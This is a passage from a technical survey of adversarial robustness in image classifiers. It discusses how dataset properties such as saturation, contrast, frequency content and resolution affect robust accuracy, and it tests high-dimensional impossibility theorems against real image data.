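| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
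| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, level 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, level ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Smoothing the MNIST images lowered robust accuracy by 12 points but barely lowered clean accuracy. Fully saturating the CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the clean accuracy of the same networks fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. At full saturation, the attack changed the network's answer on fewer than 1% of images, so the network would have made nearly all the remaining errors without the attack.

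This is consistent with the finding that thresholding filters did nothing for CIFAR-10, because the attacker acts at a different stage. A thresholding filter receives a photograph that the attacker has already altered. Here the picture is saturated first, and the attacker can then change its pixel values by at most 8/255.

Saturation at level 8 moves the two shades nearest mid-grey in an ordinary image file, 127/255 and 128/255, to about 0.375 and 0.625. Both are then four times the attack budget away from a cut-off at 0.5, so no attack within the budget can push any pixel across it. An ordinary network trained on black-and-white images, with this cut-off in front of it, would keep its 80.3% accuracy under every such attack at level 8 and above, slightly more than adversarial training achieved. This also removes a worry about gradient masking, because a score near 80% is attainable whether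 or not PGD was strong enough to test it.

At level 4 the two shades are each 0.0313 from the cut-off, and the budget is 0.0314. If the budget were a fifth of one percent smaller, thresholding would again give 80.3%. Adversarial training reached 64.0%. Some of the sensitivity in the table therefore seems to come from which solutions the training method finds, as well as from what the images allow.

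On this evidence, pixel values only partly explain the original contrast between the datasets. Even on the most heavily smoothed MNIST, robust accuracy was still 83.1%, at a perturbation budget almost ten times the one at which it was 43.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Certificates, brightness and edges

Ding and colleagues also trained a small network on binarized MNIST with a method that produces certificates. Its clean accuracy was 97.65%, and they proved that no attack within 0.3 can raise its test error above 3.00%. On ordinary MNIST, the same method guaranteed only that the error stays below 37.70%. This gap overstates the difference in actual robustness, because PGD broke about 5% of images on their adversarially trained network for ordinary MNIST. A certificate that is loose on grey pixels could account for much of the rest of the gap. The 3.00% bound still proves that high clean and robust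 accuracy can coexist on a dataset that looks almost identical to MNIST to a person.

Pixel values also vary for ordinary reasons such as lighting and camera settings. Gamma correction, a standard adjustment of exposure, replaces each value x with x^γ, which brightens a picture when γ is below 1 and darkens it when γ is above 1. Ding and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with γ from 0.6 to 1.4 and retrained on each. Clean accuracy hardly changed with ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with adversarial training. Two research groups using the same defence on photographs of the same objects could therefore report quite different robust accuracies because the lighting differed.

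Fashion-MNIST shows that a dataset can be harder in one sense and easier in another. Ding and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment on its pictures of clothing after running an edge detector over them, which reduced each picture to thin outlines in two pixel values.

| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
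| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines carry less information than the original pictures, and an ordinary network classifies them less accurately, but accuracy under attack is 21 points higher on the outlines. A researcher who chose them as a harder test than MNIST because of their lower clean accuracy would have picked a dataset on which robustness is easy to achieve. As with saturation, the result does not make edge detection a defence for the original pictures, because an attacker could alter the pictures before the detector runs.

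### Explanations that fell short

Saturation changes several things at once, and Ding and colleagues tried to find out which of them matters. One candidate was the volume of changes allowed to the attacker. Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, this volume is smaller around a binarized CIFAR-10 image than around an original by a factor of about 2^2,988. To test its effect, they let PGD push values below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy went from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the binarized ones. The largest fall was 2 points, on binarized MNIST. Successful attacks evidently depend on particular directions of change, and a larger allowed volume helps them little.

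Distance between classes looked more promising, since larger distances went with higher robust accuracy across the altered datasets. To measure it, Ding and colleagues averaged each image's ℓ2 distance to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, then averaged the smallest tenth of these values within each class. This differs from separation, which is the single smallest distance between two examples with different labels. To test the link, they reduced the contrast of original and binarized MNIST until the distances between classes matched those of smoothed MNIST, then retrained.

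| Distance between classes | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, reduced contrast | Binarized MNIST, reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The datasets in each row are equally far apart by this measure, yet their robust accuracies differ by up to 9 points. The last column matches what thresholding would predict. For the bottom row of that column, Ding and colleagues cut the contrast to 79%, which puts black at about 0.1 and white at about 0.9. Both are about 0.4 from a cut-off at 0.5, which is more than the attack budget of 0.3, so thresholding still undoes the attack. Smoothing adds grey pixels between black and white, but these barely change the average distance between whole images.

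Larger networks did not remove the difference either. At every width, robust accuracy on test images was at least 30 points higher for binarized CIFAR-10 than for the original. Widening the network sixteenfold on original CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 32.4% to 90.3% on training images, but only from 35.0% to 43.2% on test images, where it peaked at 45.5% at an intermediate width. On MNIST, robust accuracy stopped improving at about the standard network size.

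The evidence on training data is less conclusive. When Ding and colleagues varied the number of training images from 1,000 to the full set, robust accuracy levelled off at 27,000 on the MNIST versions but was still rising at 50,000 on the CIFAR-10 versions, so they could not rule out that more data would narrow the gap. Later results suggest that it might. Wu and colleagues' transformers, trained on real and generated pictures, reach 74.97% robust accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 at the same budget and under a stronger attack. Their methods might also exceed 80% on saturated images, so the current size of the gap is unclear, but the 36-point gap measured in 2019 is not a fixed property of the photographs.

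Ding and colleagues did not find a definitive explanation. The lack of pixel values in the middle of the range is consistent with many of their results, but it cannot explain all of them, because binarized MNIST and binarized CIFAR-10 both have only two pixel values, yet their robust accuracies respond differently to extra training data.

### Holding the network fixed and changing the task

Ding and colleagues used different architectures for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, enlarged MNIST digits to 32×32 and copied them into three colour channels so that identical networks could handle both datasets. They trained each of three architectures 20 times per dataset, starting each MNIST network from the same random weights as its CIFAR-10 counterpart. They used standard training and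 attacked the networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method.

They summarized each network in one number, where f(ε) is its accuracy under an attack of size ε:

$$R=\frac{1}{0.3\,f(0)}\int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

R is the average accuracy over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3, divided by the clean accuracy f(0). A network that no attack affects scores 1. The division keeps MNIST from looking more robust just because digits are easier to classify.

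Kunhardt and colleagues then separated the effect of the images from the effect of the task. They blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts, and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object.

| Fully trained network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Blended images, naming the digit | Blended images, naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small convolutional) | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
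| ResNet50 (deep convolutional) | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Robustness was far higher on MNIST with every architecture, so the choice of network does not explain the difference. On the blended images, networks that classified digits scored well over twice as high as networks that classified objects, again with every architecture. Both tasks used images from the same distribution, so the labels must also affect robustness.

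It is less clear what "task" means here. A white stroke on a black background is a much stronger signal than most differences between a cat and a dog, and blending halves the contrast of both. The allowed perturbation may therefore be smaller relative to the digit than to the object. Blending also explains some of the fall in robustness from MNIST to blended digits, because it halves the contrast of the strokes while the perturbation stays the same size.

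Scores around 0.1 are hard to tell apart because random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and many of the CIFAR-10 networks were near or below that level for most of the range. A stronger attack would lower the MNIST scores as well, since ordinary MNIST networks have 0% accuracy under strong attacks at 0.3. These experiments therefore show how quickly undefended networks fail, but not which dataset will respond better to adversarial training.

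Kunhardt and colleagues also trained networks on one dataset and then retrained them on the other. A LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 and then MNIST scored 0.50, and one trained in the reverse order scored 0.11. Both scores are close to those of networks trained only on the second dataset, so the first dataset had little effect on final robustness.

### A change that preserves every distance

Saturation and blending both alter the distances between images. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) changed the images while preserving these distances. They used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from broad, smooth ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). They swapped the weights of the low and high frequencies and converted the result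 back into pixels. Because the swap only reorders the weights, it loses no information and leaves every ℓ2 distance the same, so a fixed ℓ2 budget stays the same size relative to the distances between images.

They measured the smallest ℓ2 change within each frequency band that altered a network's answer. Ordinary MNIST and ImageNet networks were easy to fool with low-frequency changes and hard to fool with high-frequency ones. After the swap and retraining, this pattern largely reversed. If the architecture or the training algorithm had caused the original pattern, it should not have changed. The reversal was less obvious on CIFAR-10, because those networks were already sensitive to changes at all frequencies.

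A further experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the same interpretation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images, and a network trained on these filtered images was very hard to fool with high-frequency changes. It still classified 89.67% of test images correctly. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so the comparison would be misleading without retraining.

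These experiments explain the directions in which undefended networks are weak, but they do not measure robust accuracy at a set budget. Where the useful information lies in the frequency spectrum also affects whether a defence works. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and its low-frequency version. Against PGD at a budget of 0.03, this gave up to 41% robust accuracy on SVHN and none on CIFAR-10. The useful information is mostly in the low frequencies in SVHN's house numbers, but spread across the spectrum in CIFAR-10. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks also differed between the two datasets.

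### Lost information and unequal budgets

If the architecture, training procedure, labels and number of images stay the same, a large change in robust accuracy after retraining must come from the altered images. The experiment cannot show which altered property caused the change. Two mistakes can also make the comparison itself misleading.

The alteration may remove information that the classifier needs. One check is whether the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier stays nearly the same. Saturation at level 8 passes, since clean accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 93.3%, but level ∞ fails, since it falls to 80.3%. The rise in robust accuracy from 43.2% to 78.1% at level 8 is therefore better evidence than the headline figure of 79.7%. Strictly speaking, only level ∞ destroys information. The formula can still be inverted at level 64, but it squeezes all the lighter shades into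 the range from 0.92 to 1, and a real network loses 5 points of accuracy where an ideal classifier would lose none.

Clean accuracy can miss subtler changes in difficulty. *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* reports that models are more robust on images that people recognize quickly than on images that take people several seconds, and that defences help more on the quickly recognized images. An alteration that leaves images recognizable could therefore lower robustness by making them slower to recognize. Rebuilt images may also fail to isolate the intended property. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that this happened with versions of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only features that small perturbations cannot reverse, and attributes the remaining vulnerability of networks trained on them to the crude way the images were rebuilt.

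The other mistake is to change the contrast without scaling the attack budget to match. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, retrained networks on images with half, normal and double contrast, and attacked them all with the same ℓ∞ budgets. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed around 98%, but the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points worse under attack at 2/255, and the gap reached 33 points at 16/255. They concluded that higher contrast usually improves robustness. But halving the contrast doubles the relative size of every attack, so much of this gap would appear even if the networks had learned the same thing. It would be fairer to compare the half-contrast result at 4/255 with the normal-contrast result at 8/255.

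Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, show how much results can depend on whether the attack budget is scaled with image contrast. They took the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and, without retraining it, reduced the contrast of the test images to 90%. The network still classified 98.3% of them correctly. With the budget kept at 0.3, an attack succeeded on 75.2% of the correctly classified images, up from 9.7% for the original images. With the budget reduced in proportion, to 0.27, it succeeded on 15.2%.

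Scaling the attack budget down with the contrast did not always keep the network robust. At 70% contrast and a budget of 0.21, attacks still succeeded on 82.5% of the images, presumably because the network's learned thresholds no longer suited the lower-contrast images. Retraining makes a large difference. Ding and colleagues cut MNIST's contrast to 93%, retrained, kept the full budget of 0.3, and still measured 94.9% robust accuracy.

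Saturation probably improves robustness partly by raising contrast, which makes a fixed budget less threatening, but contrast doesn't explain the whole effect. Among the datasets with matched distances, binarized MNIST at 79% contrast was still 9 points more robust than smoothed MNIST, whose strokes kept their full brightness.

For some changes, no single rescaling of the perturbation budget is correct. Gamma correction with γ = 1.4 shrinks small differences between dark pixels near 0.2 by about a quarter and enlarges those between bright pixels near 0.8 by about as much. Changing resolution raises a similar difficulty, even in image sets that isolate it, such as those in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). In such cases it is better to measure robust accuracy over a range of budgets on both versions of the dataset. If one accuracy curve is a stretched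 copy of the other, the change may have only altered the scale.

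## Testing a theory's assumptions on real images: does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Several theorems published in 2018 and 2019 imply that, for certain kinds of high-dimensional data, most inputs have an adversarial example close by, whatever classifier or defence is used. An image's dimension is the number of values in it, which ranges from 784 for MNIST to 150,528 for ImageNet. If photographs met the theorems' assumptions, robust image classifiers would be impossible, and larger images might well be harder to protect.

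The proofs are sound for the distributions they describe, but they apply to photographs only if photographs are spread out as the proofs assume. Researchers have found ways to measure this spread.

### Two spheres and a tiny error rate

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a simple task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). The classifier receives a random point from one of two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and must identify which sphere it is on. Measuring the point's distance from the centre solves the task perfectly.

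A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. It was then attacked with a version of PGD that keeps the altered point on its own sphere, so that the true label never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

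Errors can be this rare and still this close because of the geometry of the sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically around 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on the 1% of points with the largest first coordinate, which form a cap around one pole. That cap begins where the first coordinate reaches about 0.104. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is only about 0.1 away from an error. Every other arrangement of the errors puts them closer still, on average. Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to bound the average distance d(E) from a random point to the nearest error, roughly as follows:

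$$d(E)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\mu(E)\big)}{\sqrt n}$$

Here E is the set of misclassified points, μ(E) is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.1 to 0.2 requires cutting the error rate from 1.3% to about four in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Wherever they could measure an error rate, the distance was close to the maximum the formula allows.

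The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors. One of the three designs squares its hidden values, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but attacks succeeded. Its ellipsoid was the wrong length along well over half of its 500 axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. So even on this dataset, high dimension makes small error rates dangerous, but it does not make errors unavoidable.

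Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether MNIST behaves like a sphere. A sphere is equally wide in every direction, but MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, so an error region at the far end of the widest one can be a long way from most digits. The researchers found one containing 1% of the images at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. This is about a fifth of the distance possible at a similar error rate, so no bound that depends only on the error rate can explain the network's weakness.

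### The cube bound and its density ceiling

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used a more realistic space, the cube of all images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

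$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U_c is the density ceiling, the highest value that the class's probability density reaches anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1, the lowest possible value. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, a typo that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects.)

The points that the classifier does not label c fill at least half the cube's volume, and nearly every point in a cube is close to any set that large. The safe images, those labelled c and farther than ε from any other label, must therefore fit into a small volume, which is less than 0.7% of the cube at ε = 1. Multiplying that volume by the density ceiling gives the largest share of the class that could be safe.

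For an evenly spread class, more than 99% of images are therefore vulnerable at ε = 1, a small distance in a cube whose diagonal is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. But an evenly spread class consists of random noise. Real digits fill a tiny part of the cube, so their probability density there must be high. If each of MNIST's 784 values could vary over only half of its range, the class would fill 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube and U_c would be at least 2⁷⁸⁴. The bound would then stay below zero until ε passed 13, far above the ℓ2 budget of 1.5 that Schott and colleagues used on MNIST.

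The formula is weaker still for ℓ∞ attacks. At 8/255 it gives about 1 − 5U_c, which is negative even for pure noise. Shafahi and colleagues derived a tighter version, but it helps only when the classifier assigns class c a very small share of the cube, as could happen with ImageNet's thousand classes.

They tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST, replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels, which raises the dimension but adds no information. They proved that every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable at ℓ2 distance ε if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable at bε, with the same probability. As the dimension rises, the upper bound on the density of the image distribution rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the higher dimension.

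Networks matched this prediction only with adversarial training. With it, the ℓ2 distance needed to fool them doubled when the digit images grew from 28×28 to 56×56, and doubled again at 112×112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the images grew, so their extra weakness came from their training.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST at 56×56, which has 3,136 values per image, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The dimensions are nearly equal, so dimension cannot explain the difference. The researchers attributed it to CIFAR-10's lower density ceiling, because photographs vary in more complicated ways than digits, and suggested that the limit on robustness is lower for CIFAR-10. But they did not measure the ceiling, and robust accuracy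 on CIFAR-10 has since risen, so the networks of 2018 were not at the limit.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a related result for images made by a generative model, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. If the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution and a small change in them makes only a small change in the image, then every classifier has adversarial examples. In a standard Gaussian of any dimension, at least 84% of points lie within distance 1 of any set that holds half the probability, so a small change in the random numbers is often enough to reach another class. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the smoothness of the best generative models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN to derive approximate limits on robustness. These limits apply to generated images, which may differ from real ones, as Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) point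 out in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*.

### Measuring concentration in real datasets

Behind all these results is concentration of measure, the tendency of some high-dimensional distributions to place nearly every point close to any set that holds a fair share of the probability. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, worked out how to estimate it from a sample of images. For a distribution μ, they define

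$$h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\mu(E)\ge\alpha\}$$

E is a possible set of errors that contains at least a share α of the images, and E_ε consists of E and every image within ε of it. The function h is the smallest share of the images that E_ε can contain. Any classifier with error rate α must therefore be wrong on at least a share h of the images under attack. If the distribution is concentrated, h is large even for small α, because nearly all images lie within ε of every possible E.

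Nobody can search all sets, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched a family of simple ones. For ℓ∞ attacks, they found dense clusters of images, enclosed them in boxes and put the errors outside the boxes. Prescott and colleagues later searched half-spaces, regions on one side of a flat boundary. On Gaussian data, where the correct share of safe points is 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%, while the older method found no set that left any point safe.

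| Set of errors | MNIST, clean error | MNIST, error within ℓ∞ 0.3 | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, error within ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network (Mądry and colleagues) | 1.20% | 10.70% | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| Outside boxes, similar clean error | 1.35% | 8.28% | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| Outside boxes, chosen for about 1% and 5% clean error | 1.15% | 7.24% | 5.94% | 18.13% |
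| Half-space | 1.25% | 1.75% | 5.22% | 6.28% |

From the boxes alone, Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit and the CIFAR-10 network far from it. With half-spaces, an error region of 1.25% needs to grow only to 1.75% under attack, so the MNIST network also had a lot of room for improvement. The boxes gave too pessimistic a figure for CIFAR-10 as well, since a later network, the RobustBench leader, has a robust error of 26.3%, below the 29.21% in the table, with less than half the clean error.

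Prescott and colleagues found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, where a 5.33% region grew to 6.04% at a budget of 0.1, and on SVHN, where a 5.23% region grew to 5.56% at 0.01. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on these datasets.

That is good evidence against one explanation of adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that robust classifiers can be built in practice. A classifier whose errors all fell inside the half-space would have to be correct everywhere outside it, and building one would require already knowing the true labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the measurement misstates the realistic limit because it ignores labels. A real classifier's errors tend to fall on ambiguous images, and they can't all be confined to a remote part of the dataset.

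### Pairing images from different classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did use the labels. An attacker with a budget of ε can turn two images into the same picture if they are within 2ε of each other. If the two images belong to different classes, no classifier can get both right under attack.

Suppose there are 100 images in each of two classes, and 20 images from one class can be paired with 20 from the other in this way. Every classifier then gets at least 20 of the 200 images wrong, an error of 10%. Finding the best pairing is an optimal-transport problem, in which one matches two distributions at the lowest total cost. Here a pair costs 0 if the attacker can make its members identical and 1 otherwise. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the lowest possible error under attack, when the classes are equally likely,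 is exactly

$$\tfrac12\,(1-C)$$

where C is the average cost of the best matching. In the example, 80 of the 100 pairs cost 1, so C is 0.8 and the error is 10%. Unlike the cube bound, this one needs no assumption about density.

Prescott and colleagues computed the bound for pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared it with the error of adversarially trained networks. The networks' error exceeded the bound, and the gap grew with the attack budget and was largest on CIFAR-10. They note that the bound is close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks, so it rules out very little.

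A bound computed from a finite set of images holds for that set. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, which would raise the bound. The bound is still a useful check on a new dataset when its value is high, because this shows that the perturbation budget is too large for any defence.

### Images with a known best classifier

The gap between a trained network and a theoretical limit would be easier to interpret if we knew the best possible classifier. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) constructed realistic image distributions for which they could compute it. On some of these distributions the best classifier was robust, but convolutional networks trained on the same images were vulnerable. Support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which classify an input by its distance from selected training examples, consistently learned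 robust classifiers from the same data. Richardson and Weiss saw the same trend with real images from several datasets.

Both methods used the same images, so neither the images nor their dimension can explain the difference in robustness. The network's design or training must matter. But the comparison with the best classifier covers only the constructed distributions, because nobody knows the best classifier for real photographs.

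*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) gives a similar example with models fitted to MNIST zeros and sixes. Each model describes the 784 pixel values using a smaller number of hidden variables. On an example image, the best classifier for the model failed at an ℓ2 distance of 22.6 with one hidden variable, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. The number of pixels was always 784, so the change in robustness came from the number of independent ways the images could vary.

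### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reversed the cube bound's argument. If a robust classifier exists, most images of each class must be safe. The safe images of at least one class fit into a very small volume, so most of that class's probability must lie in that volume.

In the terms that later work uses, a class is localized if a region S holds at least a share 1 − b of its probability and has volume

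$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-an}$$

where n is the dimension, C a constant and a the rate at which the volume shrinks. Pal and colleagues call this property "concentrated", which invites confusion with concentration of measure. The two have opposite implications: concentration of measure puts nearly every image near an error, while localization is what makes robustness possible.

A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, at a rate that depends on the attack budget. Localization alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore gave a stronger condition, that the classes are also well separated, and proved that it guarantees a robust classifier exists. This condition is much harder to test on photographs, because it depends on where whole distributions lie, not just how much space they occupy.

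### The same pictures at several resolutions

Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested the weaker condition in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, published in June 2026. Earlier measurements had used only small images, and comparisons across dimensions had often used datasets with different contents. Goradel and colleagues shrank large images instead, so the contents stayed the same as the dimension changed. They used VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 computer-generated images to be classified by which of ten image generators made them.

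To estimate how much room a class takes up, they drew the smallest box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n}$$

If λ is positive and constant, the volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. The average λ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, which means the typical side of a VegSeed box shrank from about 45% of the full pixel range to about 5%. Over the same change in resolution, the average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

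The exact values are uncertain. A box fitted to images in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than n images, and a 96×96 colour image has 27,648 values. Goradel and colleagues therefore expanded each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, so the boxes may be thinner than the true distributions, especially at 96×96.

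For the cube bound, precision hardly matters. A class that fits inside a box must have a density ceiling of at least one over the box's volume. Writing γ for mean squared error, the average squared change per pixel value, the bound can then be no better than

$$1-\frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

The bound is informative only if πγ is about as large as λ. With λ = 0.80, γ would have to be about 0.25, which means typically changing every pixel value by half its full range. Successful attacks in the study needed a γ below 0.001. Even if the estimates of λ were a hundred times too high, the bound would still be negative, so it gives no information about these images.

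Goradel and colleagues then attacked real networks at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They combined each of four architectures with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or a denoising step, giving 192 networks across the three datasets. For each network, they measured the mean squared error at which an attack could fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This error fell substantially between 64 and 400 pixels on every dataset, even for the most robust network at each resolution.

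Whether this means the networks became less robust depends on how one measures the attack. The total ℓ2 distance is √(nγ), and n is 39 times larger at 400 pixels than at 64. The distances below follow from the published mean squared errors.

| Most robust network at each resolution | Mean squared error at 64, in millionths | Mean squared error at 400, in millionths | ℓ2 distance at 64 | ℓ2 distance at 400 |
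|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 56.8 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 3.08 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

On VegSeed, the typical change per pixel value fell from 6.6 brightness levels at 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400, while the total distance rose by more than half. The best network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet50 at 400, so some of the change may come from the architecture. On Food-30, the total distance rose for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. The larger images would therefore seem safer under a fixed ℓ2 budget.

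Results on ResynthDB are less uniform. Total distance fell for seven of its 16 combinations, all of them MobileNets or ResNet50s. An adversarially trained MobileNet went from 0.93 to 0.32, so it became easier to fool by either measure. The task may explain this, because the traces an image generator leaves could be faint and fine-grained, and shrinking a picture would remove many of them. A network working at 400 pixels could then be relying on details that are absent at 64, and the two resolutions would pose different problems.

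Mean squared error better indicates how visible an attack is, and it stays constant when MNIST images are enlarged, which doesn't change the problem. The result holds by this measure, since the networks that Goradel and colleagues trained were easier to fool at higher resolution with the same amount of noise per pixel. If VegSeed had behaved like enlarged MNIST, the total distance at 400 pixels would have been about 18 instead of 4.6.

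But the higher dimension does not force this decline. A classifier for 400-pixel pictures could average each one down to 64 pixels and pass it to a network trained on pictures shrunk that way. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a perturbation, so an attacker would need at least as much noise per pixel as against the small pictures. The larger pictures therefore allow at least as much robustness by this measure, though the networks trained on them did not achieve it. The averaging classifier would lose some clean accuracy, which was typically lower at low resolution.

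The training procedure may have contributed to the decline. Goradel and colleagues used training attacks of up to 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had that ℓ2 length, as is usual, the attack could move a picture by at most 2. That limit allows a mean squared error of up to 326 millionths at 64 pixels, but only 8 millionths at 400 pixels. But ordinary training gave a similar decline, from 13.5 millionths to 1.72 for an undefended ResNet50 on Food-30, so weaker training attacks cannot be the whole explanation.

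Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the images or in the networks. Richardson and Weiss's results suggest that it lies in the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also suggests this, since it proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. They proved that in high dimensions these attacks need hardly more distortion than attacks that accept any wrong label, provided that every label keeps a fixed share of the cube and the density ceiling stays bounded. As predicted, the extra mean squared error shrank in their experiments as resolution rose. But their measurements of λ show that these images don't meet the density condition, so the proof does not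 explain this result.

### From a theorem to photographs

A theorem about an invented distribution can refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. The two-spheres example shows that a classifier can misclassify fewer than one input in a million and still have errors near most inputs. It also shows that adversarial examples need not be unnatural inputs, since every one the attack found was on the sphere.

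The same theorem cannot show how vulnerable photographs are unless its assumptions hold for them at a realistic attack budget. The cube bound fails this test by a factor of hundreds on the three datasets at several resolutions, and measured concentration is too weak to explain the errors of networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When an assumption fails, the impossibility result does not apply, but robustness may still be unachievable. The best evidence that robustness is achievable is a classifier that achieves it, such as the support vector machines of Richardson and Weiss or the networks that have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

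To apply such a theorem to a new dataset, one can estimate the quantity it depends on, insert the perturbation budget and check whether the bound is above zero. For the cube bound, that quantity is the density ceiling. For concentration, it is how fast the best half-space of errors grows under attack, which Prescott and colleagues could estimate from several thousand images. The pairing bound needs only the distances between images of different classes. Theorems about how much clean accuracy a robust model must lose, or how much training data it needs, also rest on invented distributions and need the same test.

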